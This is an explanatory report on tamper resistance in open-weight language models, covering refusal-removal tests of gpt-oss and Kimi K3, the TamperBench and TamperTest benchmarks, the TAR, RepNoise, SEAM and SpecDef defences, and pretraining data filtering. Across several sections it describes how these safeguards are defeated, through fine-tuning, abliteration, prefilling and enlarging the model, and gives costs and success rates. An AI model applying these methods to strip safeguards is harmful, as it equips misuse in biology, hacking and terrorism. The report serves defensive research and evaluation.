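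On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests and found it about level with o3 and three to five points better than R1 with web access. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it scored below human experts even after the extra training.

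The hacking version's score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no model in the comparison completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, which OpenAI had already tried to fix in earlier training. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts would be feasible for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but would probably set off alarms on a live network.

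OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. The findings contributed to the decision to publish the model. SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

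This was the most serious test of its kind that any developer had described by then. The attacker's budget was far more than most criminals could spend, and few attackers could match the skill of OpenAI's staff. Several comparisons also made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to rival open models, because the testers didn't fine-tune the rivals or, in most cases, give them web access. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision. Wallace and colleagues list ways a better attacker might have gone further. The training data was fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and nobody tried putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

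They also warn against relying too heavily on comparisons with models that are already public. If every developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last one, each release looks harmless by comparison, but the models can still become very dangerous over time.

Like other pre-release tests, this one left no trace in the published file. But an inspector with enough money and expertise could run a similar test on the file, whereas testing a tuna can't show whether fishermen followed a rule about how to catch it.

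### TamperBench and TamperTest

A test like OpenAI's is too expensive to repeat on dozens of models. Two academic projects published in 2026 use smaller attacks under standard conditions so that anyone can compare the results.

Hossain and colleagues ran TamperBench on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Of the nine attacks they used, six were harmful fine-tuning, two were harmless fine-tuning, and one disturbed the model's internal activity. Attackers can choose their training settings, so the software tried 40 combinations for each pairing of model and attack and kept the most harmful result. A scoring program rated each reply to a dangerous request from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was.

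An altered model counted only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge. Without this condition, the search can produce badly damaged models. When the search aimed only for harmful replies, one version of Qwen3 fell from 59% to 18% on the test. It complied with almost any request but was probably too damaged to be much help to a criminal.

At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models, and every model's worst score was above 0.74. Average scores for the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning ranged from 0.76 to 0.84. Hossain and colleagues also tried a few attacks on larger models and found that size gave no protection. A 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version under the same kind of attack. The scores mostly measure whether a model complies, because a specific and convincing answer can still be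 wrong. When a larger model complies, its answer is more likely to be useful.

TamperTest measures knowledge instead. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, put eleven models through four fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each, and stopped every 100 steps to ask multiple-choice questions. Some of the questions covered hazardous biology and the rest covered general subjects. At step $t$, safety $S(t)$ is the share of hazardous questions the model gets wrong and capability $C(t)$ is the share of general questions it gets right. The tamper resistance integral adds up their product over the whole attack:

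$$\mathrm{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

The published scores are all below 1, so the attack's length is evidently set to 1, which makes the integral an average. A model that answered 40% of the hazardous questions and 60% of the general ones correctly throughout would score (1 − 0.4) × 0.6 = 0.36. Because the two numbers are multiplied, a model can't score well by losing its general abilities. Measuring during the attack also distinguishes a model that resists for 400 steps from one that fails at step 50, even if their final results are the same.

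Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini scored highest, at 0.358. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights scored higher than the versions with 0.6 billion and 4 billion, so size again made no consistent difference. A Llama 3 model that researchers had trained to resist tampering scored lowest, at 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. It got nearly all the hazardous questions wrong, but it also got most of the general ones wrong. Hossain and colleagues found the same problem with this model. Before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on their general test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version.

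The rest of the ranking is hard to interpret. Dahlgren and Muhamed used 100 questions per subject test, so chance alone can easily move a single result by five percentage points. The best specially trained Llama beat the ordinary one by 0.321 to 0.316, and the ordinary one was a slightly newer version, Llama 3.1. The score also mixes resistance to tampering with lack of knowledge. Most of the eleven models had never had any biology removed, and a model that had little knowledge of biology in the first place gets credit for safety. That lack of knowledge may be just as useful to the public, but a developer can't conclude from the score that its safeguard worked.

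### A file, an attacker and a budget

Hossain and colleagues also ran a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. Against this attack, one defence cut a Qwen3 model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. When they ran a full-strength fine-tuning attack on the same defended models, every one scored 0.82 or higher. A developer who had run only the first test could truthfully have reported a large improvement in safety.

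A claim that a model resists tampering is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the file, the type of attacker and the budget. Safes have long had similar ratings. An American TL-30 label means that testers with a stated set of tools failed to get through the door in 30 minutes of work, but it doesn't cover longer attempts or other tools.

Let $A$ be all the attacks that somebody could carry out within a budget, $A'$ the ones that the testers tried, and $H(a)$ the harm that the model can do after attack $a$. Then

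$$\max_{a \in A'} H(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} H(a)$$

Trying another attack can make the worst result found so far worse, but never better. One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but even after many failed attacks, the next one might work. More testing still makes a pass more convincing, especially when the testers are skilled and have no stake in the result.

In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI found the model potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI tested this only with cleverly worded requests. It adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around the model's safeguards, however well it resists such requests.

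Someone who strips the refusals from a model can publish the result, whereas a burglar who opens one safe has to start again on the next. Even if removing the refusals costs a million dollars, only one person has to spend it, and most people who use the altered model will have spent nothing. If a product rule on tamper resistance is meant to protect the public from altered copies, the relevant budget is therefore that of the best-equipped person willing to share their work.

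### Kimi K3

Two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint test of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The testers used K3 through a hosted service and did not fine-tune it, so the results describe the original model, with its refusal training intact.

TechInformed reports that the simulated network attack has 32 mostly sequential steps, from exploring the network and breaking into a website, through stealing passwords and moving between machines, to copying data out. K3 completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the first 17 make up rather less than half the work. Four hosted models had completed the attack in earlier tests, and the best two did so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

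Ten attempts are too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely. With one success, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45%. The conditions also favoured K3, because the network was deliberately built with a route to the target and nothing happened when K3 did things that would have triggered an alarm in a real company.

Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, which would cost between $300 and $1,500 at K3's listed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026). If the true success rate were one in ten, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success and cost at most $15,000. This would be much harder on a real network with staff watching it, because the first failures might alert them.

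K3 produced these results without any tampering because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Removing its refusals would therefore make little difference to a hacker, though it might matter a good deal for requests that K3 does refuse. Further training in hacking hardly helped gpt-oss, but one result on an older, much weaker model is limited evidence of what such training would do for K3. UK AISI planned to retest K3 once the weights were public, using the broader set of tasks it had given to other open-weight models.

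By August 5, nine days after the release, a copy of K3 with weakened refusals was available on Hugging Face. It appears to be a re-post from another account, so an earlier copy probably existed. The uploader claims that more than 98% of the safeguards were removed, but this figure seems to measure how much the weights changed rather than how often the altered model still refuses.

K3 is so large that anyone who wants to use an altered copy has to rent suitable machines or find a host willing to run it. Smaller models don't present this obstacle, and many altered versions of them are available. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study of open-weight models that people had modified to weaken their safeguards, covers 8,608 online repositories.

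### Misuse outside the laboratory

The clearest evidence of harm concerns images. Casper and colleagues cite findings that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite research identifying text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

There is good evidence that altered models will help with terrorism, but much less evidence about how often terrorists use them. In a pilot test that Tech Against Terrorism reported in July 2026, 27 models were given requests for help with terrorist activity, each asked once with no follow-up. The models fully refused 57% of the time. Two were altered copies that anyone could download from public sites, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The unaltered models were not reliable either. Changing the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research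 raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

The same organisation also tracks real cases, and by July it had recorded more than 30 plots and attacks in which somebody used AI for operational help. These cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The count isn't limited to open-weight models, and it doesn't show how many people used a model with its refusals removed. Some terrorism researchers expect the effect to be modest, because terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. Altered models small enough to run on a laptop increasingly fit that description.

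Better figures will be hard to collect, because when somebody runs an altered model at home, the only record is on their own computer, and the police have to find that person before they can see it.

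## Training a finished model to resist tampering

Developers can try to train a finished model to keep its safeguards when someone later changes its weights. If this worked well, safety would be much closer to a property of the file, because an inspector could test the file once and the result would also hold for modified copies. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences in the past few years. Outsiders break them much sooner than their designers do, partly because of how the defences work.

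### A definition with a budget

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of a released model, and $H(\theta)$ for its score on some harmful ability, such as the share of questions about dangerous biology that it gets right. An attacker makes a change $a$, which turns the weights into $a(\theta)$ and costs $c(a)$ in money, time or training steps. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the family of changes under consideration, for example every kind of fine-tuning, and $B$ the attacker's budget. The best harmful performance the attacker can reach is

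$$R(\theta, H, \mathcal{F}, B) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{F},\; c(a) \le B} H(a(\theta))$$

A model is tamper-resistant, for that ability, family and budget, if $R$ is low. Leaving the model unchanged uses none of the budget, so $R$ is never lower than the released model's score. A bigger budget or a wider family of attacks can raise $R$ but can't reduce it. A low $R$ for fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the model resists other kinds of attack.

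Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, reverse the definition by fixing a threshold of harm and asking how many training steps an attacker needs to pass it. They say a defence works if that takes more steps than the attacker can carry out. They also require the defended model to keep its ordinary abilities, to resist training on harmful examples that the defender never used, and to remain about as easy as before to train on harmless data.

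Without conditions like these, a developer could satisfy the definition by overwriting the weights with random noise, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. This would prevent misuse but also make the model useless.

Nobody can calculate $R$ exactly, because there are too many possible changes to try. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing models by tampering with them as well as sending them hostile requests. This is similar to designing a building to bear several times its expected load, except that an attacker can search for a model's weakest point.

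### How TAR simulates an attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts its pre-attack weights to make the attacks less effective. They considered an attacker who might fine-tune for 500 steps. They excluded anyone able to spend a large share of the cost of pretraining, because such an attacker could train a model without safeguards.

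TAR starts with ordinary unlearning. When the model reads text about dangerous biology, training pushes its internal activations towards random values, until it does little better than guessing on questions about the subject. This step is fragile on its own. On a test where guessing scores 25%, unlearning alone lowered a model's score to 27%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 62% on average.

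The second stage consists of two nested loops. In the inner loop, the software fine-tunes the current model on dangerous material for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how well the attacked version predicts other dangerous text. The outer loop goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would achieve less. Tamirisa and colleagues ran the outer loop 750 times.

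Working out exactly how a change in the original weights would affect the model 64 training steps later would take far too much computing power, so TAR uses a shortcut. It finds a small change to the attacked version's weights that would make that version worse at dangerous text, then applies the same change to the original weights. This assumes that the two sets of weights are close enough for the change to have a similar effect on both.

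If the developer did only this, the model would soon lose its ordinary abilities too, so each outer step also trains it on harmless text. The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model does badly on dangerous text. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the unattacked model still predicts harmless text well and its internal numbers on that text stay close to their values before this stage. The two $\lambda$ values set the weight of each loss.

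The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues tried an obvious choice, maximizing the attacker's own loss, but that loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell as usual. They got better results by maximizing entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$. Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. Training for high entropy eventually blocked the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

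The objective averages over attacks the developer thought of, while the definition of $R$ takes the maximum over every attack within the budget, because an attacker needs only one that works. Much of TAR's later trouble comes from this difference.

### What TAR achieved and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge close to weapons work rather than weapons instructions. They measured general ability with a broad test of academic subjects, leaving out subjects related to the dangerous one. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

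| Dangerous subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | General ability, undefended | General ability, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

After the same attacks, models trained with four other unlearning methods recovered to between 61% and 66% on dangerous biology, so TAR's 35% was a large improvement. TAR also lowered the model's general ability by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A developer can preserve more of that ability by lowering $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$, but this gives less protection. With a lower value, the biology model scored 62.5% on the general test and 39.9% on dangerous biology after attack.

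TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, ordinary Llama 3 complied with 72.5% of the harmful requests in a standard set, and the TAR version complied with 63.9%.

Honest users could still train the model for some purposes. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its dangerous-biology score by only two points. But when TAR blocks an attack, the model also loses general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues accept this loss for attackers, but concede that it could also affect a harmless user whose training data includes some of the forbidden material, perhaps without the user knowing.

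### Scrambling and self-destruction

RepNoise, the method that Rosati and colleagues propose in *Representation Noising*, scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful text. It resembles TAR's unlearning stage but has no simulated attacker. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, \ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless text. The noise term measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers, and it has a minus sign, so training makes those answers less likely. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights of the three terms.

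The idea is that refusal training only bypasses a harmful ability, so an attacker can easily reconnect it, but if the defence removes the ability's internal structure, the attacker has to rebuild it. In the designers' tests on a small Llama 2 model, fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples raised the harmfulness score from 0.05 to more than 0.7 without the defence, and to no more than 0.13 with it. Extra refusal training in place of the defence made no useful difference.

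A self-destructing model is supposed to lose its general abilities when someone trains it on harmful data. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, present a method called SEAM that works on gradients, the lists of slopes that tell the training software which way to nudge each weight. Write $g_{\text{harm}}$ for the gradient on harmful data and $g_{\text{ord}}$ for the gradient on ordinary data. An attacker's training step of size $\eta$ changes the ordinary loss by about

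$$\Delta L_{\text{ord}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{harm}} \cdot g_{\text{ord}}$$

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful answers and for ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. Each training step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at everything else. Wang and colleagues report that their models stayed harmless under weak attacks and became useless under strong ones. A company that fine-tunes a model to recognise abusive messages might accidentally cause the same collapse, because its training data would contain many such messages.

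### Rerunning the designers' own tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, first released in December 2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the designers' attacks on the published RepNoise and TAR models, using the designers' code. For RepNoise, their only change was to shuffle the training examples, which the original tests had used in a fixed order. They ran each attack five times.

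That was enough to break both defences. At two of the three learning rates (how much each training step changes the model), the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as one with no defence. With TAR, each of the three repeated attacks raised the model's score on dangerous biology above 60% at least once. The designers' reported results were real, since they fell within the range of the five runs, but they were among the luckier outcomes.

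An attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. If an attack succeeds one time in five, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%.

An average across attacks can hide the ones that succeed. The original TAR evaluation covered 28 attacks, but 20 of the biology ones were variations on the same method with the same data. Two attacks used a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and trains only a small set of added weights. Both Qi and colleagues and TAR's designers found that this method defeated TAR's safeguards, but two attacks out of 28 have little effect on the average.

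Qi and colleagues also found that when TAR worked, its effect seemed to depend on the first few steps of an attack, when the gradients became very large and the resulting updates damaged the model. Ordinary techniques for stabilising early training removed most of the protection. Tamirisa and colleagues had switched to entropy to avoid a defence that acted only at the start of an attack, but apparently only partly succeeded.

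The dangerous knowledge was still in the weights. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text that contained none of the forbidden biology largely restored its score on the biology test, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely undid RepNoise. An early TAR model scored above 45% on the test without any tampering, because the testers laid out the questions differently. A later version fixed this but was too reluctant to answer harmless questions about biology.

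Tamirisa and colleagues responded by correcting their paper. They found that their supposedly harmless training data had contained a good deal of the forbidden material, and that a software bug had made the test attacks present examples in orders already used to train the defence. After the corrections, protection against the attacks they repeated still held for 500 steps but varied at 1,000. They had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps in the first version of the paper, but claim hundreds in the current one.

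TAR first appeared in August 2024. A regulator that had certified the original file based on the published evidence would have had good reason to withdraw the certificate by December, even though the file's weights had not changed.

### Attacks that need no training

TAR, RepNoise and SEAM all assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tests two easier attacks, neither of which involves training. Abliteration suppresses the internal pattern that controls refusal. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply so that it starts by agreeing.

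Most of the defended models complied with fewer than 10% of harmful requests before the attack. Afterwards they complied with between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the set of questions. The results for abliteration on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 were as follows.

| Question set | SEAM, no attack | SEAM, abliterated | TAR, no attack | TAR, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
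| BeaverTails | 2% | 73% | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 96% | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 1% | 93% | 29% | 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration, since the undefended model's figures were 85%, 97% and 97%. TAR looks better, though it lowered the model's general knowledge score from 68.0% to 47.4%. Prefilling alone was much less effective on models of this size.

These numbers need some care because Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of both defences, and their TAR faced simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps instead of 64. They also counted a success if any of 96 variants of the attack worked on a question, which favours the attacker, although ten well-chosen variants achieved 85% of the full effect on average. The TAR results are also unstable. In another of the paper's experiments with the same base model and BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time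 rather than 26%. Even if the lowest figures are right, the safeguard lets through a quarter of harmful requests, which is a lot.

The same experiment tested the defences against fine-tuning, the attack their designers had prepared for. Fine-tuning succeeded 76.6% of the time with no defence, 75.8% with RepNoise, 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR.

Kuo and colleagues widened the definition's family $\mathcal{F}$ and found that $R$ went up. This doesn't contradict TAR's designers, who had stated that they considered only fine-tuning. But someone who downloads a model has no reason to stay within the family the designers chose, especially when another attack is easier.

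Kuo and colleagues then simulated abliteration during training, just as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On a small Gemma model from Google, this cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model also began refusing 11% of harmless requests, up from none. On the larger Llama, combining the new training with TAR gave the best overall protection, but abliteration still worked 67% of the time.

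*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, also from 2026, reports similar weaknesses in three other models, including a small Llama with a self-destructing safeguard. Combining prefilling with hostile standing instructions substantially increased harmful answers, as did suppressing the refusal pattern. The paper recommends that before release, developers test models against tampering with prompts, internal activity and weights.

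An attacker can also give a model the knowledge it lacks. Casper and colleagues describe a model that had little knowledge of biological threats but could answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper. One unlearning technique prevented this, but attackers could undo it by tampering with the model. Casper and colleagues know of no tamper-resistant defence against a model that looks things up.

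Kuo and colleagues conclude that a defence which suppresses answers but leaves the knowledge in place will remain vulnerable to simple attacks. Some newer work therefore targets a model's abilities instead of its refusals. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a defence meant to stop a released model from acquiring one named ability through later training, while keeping the model useful for everything else. This goal is narrower than general safety and probably easier to test.

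### Slowing harmful learning

Another family of defences tries to slow down training itself. Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, later studied how much protection any such method could offer. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first attacked ten earlier defences at several learning rates, and all ten failed. An undefended Llama needed as few as 10 training steps to pass 60% on the dangerous-biology test, and with TAR it needed as few as 66 steps.

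The speed of training depends on curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a large nudge overshoots, so the attacker has to take smaller ones. If $L$ is the highest curvature, $d$ the distance from the starting weights to the ones the attacker wants, and $\varepsilon$ the error the attacker will accept, then in a simple case the best standard methods need about

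$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 L d^2}{\varepsilon}}$$

steps. Multiplying the curvature by 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of steps by 100.

Rosati and colleagues' own defence, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. It multiplies part of a layer by a large factor and adds another layer that cancels the effect on the output. When somebody tries to fine-tune the model, training breaks down. With a factor of 10,000, every fine-tuning run in the biology test wrecked the model. Applying the defence to OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model takes less than 15 seconds.

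SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning as thoroughly as harmful fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons to want the weights. It also fails against an attacker who understands it. Rosati and colleagues prove that if the defender's largest factor is $M$, an attacker who makes the model about $k$ times larger can reduce the factor to $M^{1/k}$. A factor of one million falls to 1,000 if the attacker doubles the model's size, to 100 if they triple it, and to 10 if they make it six times larger. Each tenfold increase in $M$ adds only a fixed amount to the model size the attacker needs to bring the factor down to a given level.

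This was tested on a very small model, with 360 million weights. When the factor was ten million, the attacker needed a model about ten times larger. Each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can provide.

The proof covers only defences that work by slowing training, and it relies on fairly standard assumptions about how these networks behave. It doesn't rule out other forms of tamper resistance. Rosati and colleagues suggest investigating encryption and hardware that checks what it is running, though a model that runs only on approved hardware would be open-weight only in a limited sense.

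### The price of a thousand steps

Suppose a new defence forces an attacker to train for 1,000 more steps. The extra cost is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{steps} \times \text{seconds per step}}{3600} \times \text{processors} \times \text{price per hour}$$

If each step takes three seconds on eight rented processors at $3 an hour each, the extra training takes 50 minutes and costs $20. These are round numbers for a model with several billion weights, but they fit Casper and colleagues' estimate of what such attacks cost.

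If the attack is unreliable and the attacker has to run it five times, it costs $100. A defence a hundred times stronger would require 100,000 extra steps, which would take three and a half days and cost $2,000, but no outside test has yet confirmed such a defence for a finished model. Slowing each step as much as the SpecDef experiment did would raise the original $20 cost to about $56.

Larger models cost more to train. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 350 times as many weights as the Llama models in these tests. If cost grew in proportion, 1,000 training steps would cost $7,000, a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed in its gpt-oss test.

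If an altered copy cost $20 to make and a thousand people download it, the defence has added two cents to the cost of each copy. Everyone who uses the original model goes without whatever general ability the developer gave up to install the defence.

### Whom a higher cost deters

Supporters of this research mostly accept that a determined attacker will overcome the defences. Tamirisa and colleagues say that tamper resistance raises an attacker's initial costs and should supplement other protections. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that even the defences they broke may make some attacks more expensive. Rosati and colleagues think that high training costs would deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a government developing weapons.

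Making tampering more expensive can deter attackers, which is how most locks work, but only if the developer raises the cost of every cheap method and people can't easily get the same ability elsewhere. Raising the price of fine-tuning from $20 to $2,000 makes no difference to someone who can use abliteration instead, and little difference if a similar model without the defence is available to download.

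People with little skill or money are also the least likely to tamper with a model themselves. They can wait for somebody else to publish an altered copy, so the defence affects them only if nobody does or if the model is too large for them to run. It directly deters only attackers who can fine-tune a model, want to keep the result to themselves, and would give up over a cost of a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. Such attackers probably exist, but nobody has counted them.

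A defence might deter more attackers if it forced them to collect specialist training data rather than just run more training steps. Tests so far give little reason to expect this from methods applied to finished models, because training on harmless data restored much of what TAR and RepNoise had supposedly removed.

The case for these defences is stronger when there is no attacker, because a company that might weaken safeguards by accident won't look for a way around them. Rosati and colleagues consider this the practical use of their work, but such companies would need a defence that allows harmless training, which SpecDef doesn't. TAR kept its protection when its designers trained the protected model on economics texts, while RepNoise lost most of its protection after training on 100 harmless examples. A developer would therefore have to test each defence on the kinds of data its customers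 use.

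## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the released weights

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, a practice called pretraining data filtering. An attacker who removes a filtered model's refusals gets little dangerous information from it and has to train it on the subject. Filtering has withstood much longer fine-tuning attacks than defences added to finished models, but it works only against some kinds of harm, and researchers disagree about how much protection it gives.

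### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

Refusal training and most unlearning methods hide what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, which further training can quickly undo.

The loss shows how much more work it takes to restore missing knowledge than to undo a refusal. Suppose the important part of an answer is ten tokens long. A model that knows the answer but normally refuses might give each token a probability of 0.9 once it starts to help, for a total loss of about 1. A model that never learned the answer might give each token a probability of 0.01, for a total loss of about 46, which the attacker's training has to bring down.

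Training a model to comply with harmful requests on one subject also makes it comply on others, but it has to learn most facts one at a time. A model trained on text about one virus learns little about another, so the attacker needs documents that cover the whole subject.

Still, anyone with the right documents can train the model on what its developer left out. A model that has learned ordinary biology already has the vocabulary and many of the concepts, so it may learn the rest fairly fast.

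### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They wanted the filtered models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons but to match the others on everything else.

Training data runs to hundreds of millions of documents, too many to check each one carefully, so the filter has two stages. The first is a word search for terms from a blocklist, which another language model generated from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. Because many harmless documents contain words like "pathogen", the remaining documents go to a classifier, a small model that estimates from a document's meaning whether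 it is dangerous.

The classifier used about 0.83% of the computing power that went into training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors.

All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, with more instructional and specialist text in the final stage, which covered the last 50 billion. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. A milder version did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it dropped 4.96%. Both versions erred towards removing too much.

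The result was hard to test because always picking the longest option on WMDP, the standard quiz on dangerous biology, scores 46%, well above the 25% for blind guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and compared the probability it assigned to each one.

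The filtered models scored no better than chance on that second version. On multiple-choice questions, they did better than chance but clearly worse than the unfiltered model. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense were no lower overall.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text that the filter had removed, for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with defences added after training. They also resisted attacks on their internal activity well when the test questions showed no answer options. The same attacks worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because the model had learned tricks for guessing.

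Each fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two processors. At $3 an hour per processor, that's about $100, which is not much of an obstacle. But the attackers started with a ready-made collection of suitable documents, which someone else might have to assemble. The test also can't show what a longer attack would achieve.

The models were weak by the standards of 2025. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the questions right on the standard quiz, and they didn't turn any of the models into assistants. They warn that better attacks than theirs probably exist.

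### A production step that an inspector can detect

An inspector can check for the effect of filtering by asking the published model questions about the dangerous subject and about related harmless ones. A low score on the dangerous subject is weak evidence of filtering unless the model scores normally on the harmless ones, because a badly trained model would do poorly on both.

A model that has unlearned a subject can produce the same pair of scores. To tell it apart from a filtered model, the inspector could fine-tune a copy on harmless text. When O'Brien and colleagues did this with ordinary encyclopedia articles, the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology didn't change. In the same test, the protection from circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous text, soon wore off.

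This test requires the weights, or an operator willing to fine-tune the model for the inspector, so open release makes it easier to run. The inspector can learn that the knowledge is missing but not how the developer left it out, which may be enough for a product rule. Enforcing a rule that prescribed a particular filter would still require someone to examine the training data.

O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading companies that had mentioned filtering by 2025 had given precise details of what or how much they removed, how they did it, or whether it worked. Outsiders could check whether it worked by testing the finished file, without the company's help.

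### When the answer is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use information that the user supplies. They had another model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then asked the filtered models each question with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary.

This is a serious gap, because many people now run models that search the web. The researchers point out that a person who can find the information can also read it without a model's help. But a capable model might explain a difficult paper to someone who couldn't otherwise follow it.

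Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail these questions even when the answer was in the prompt. The combination also resisted several other attacks better than filtering alone. But none of the defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then gave it the relevant text.

They also tried teaching a model false biology to displace accurate knowledge. They had another model rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors, then mixed the results into the final stage of training. This did no better than filtering, and it often raised the model's score on dangerous biology, possibly because the false documents still made the model more familiar with the subject.

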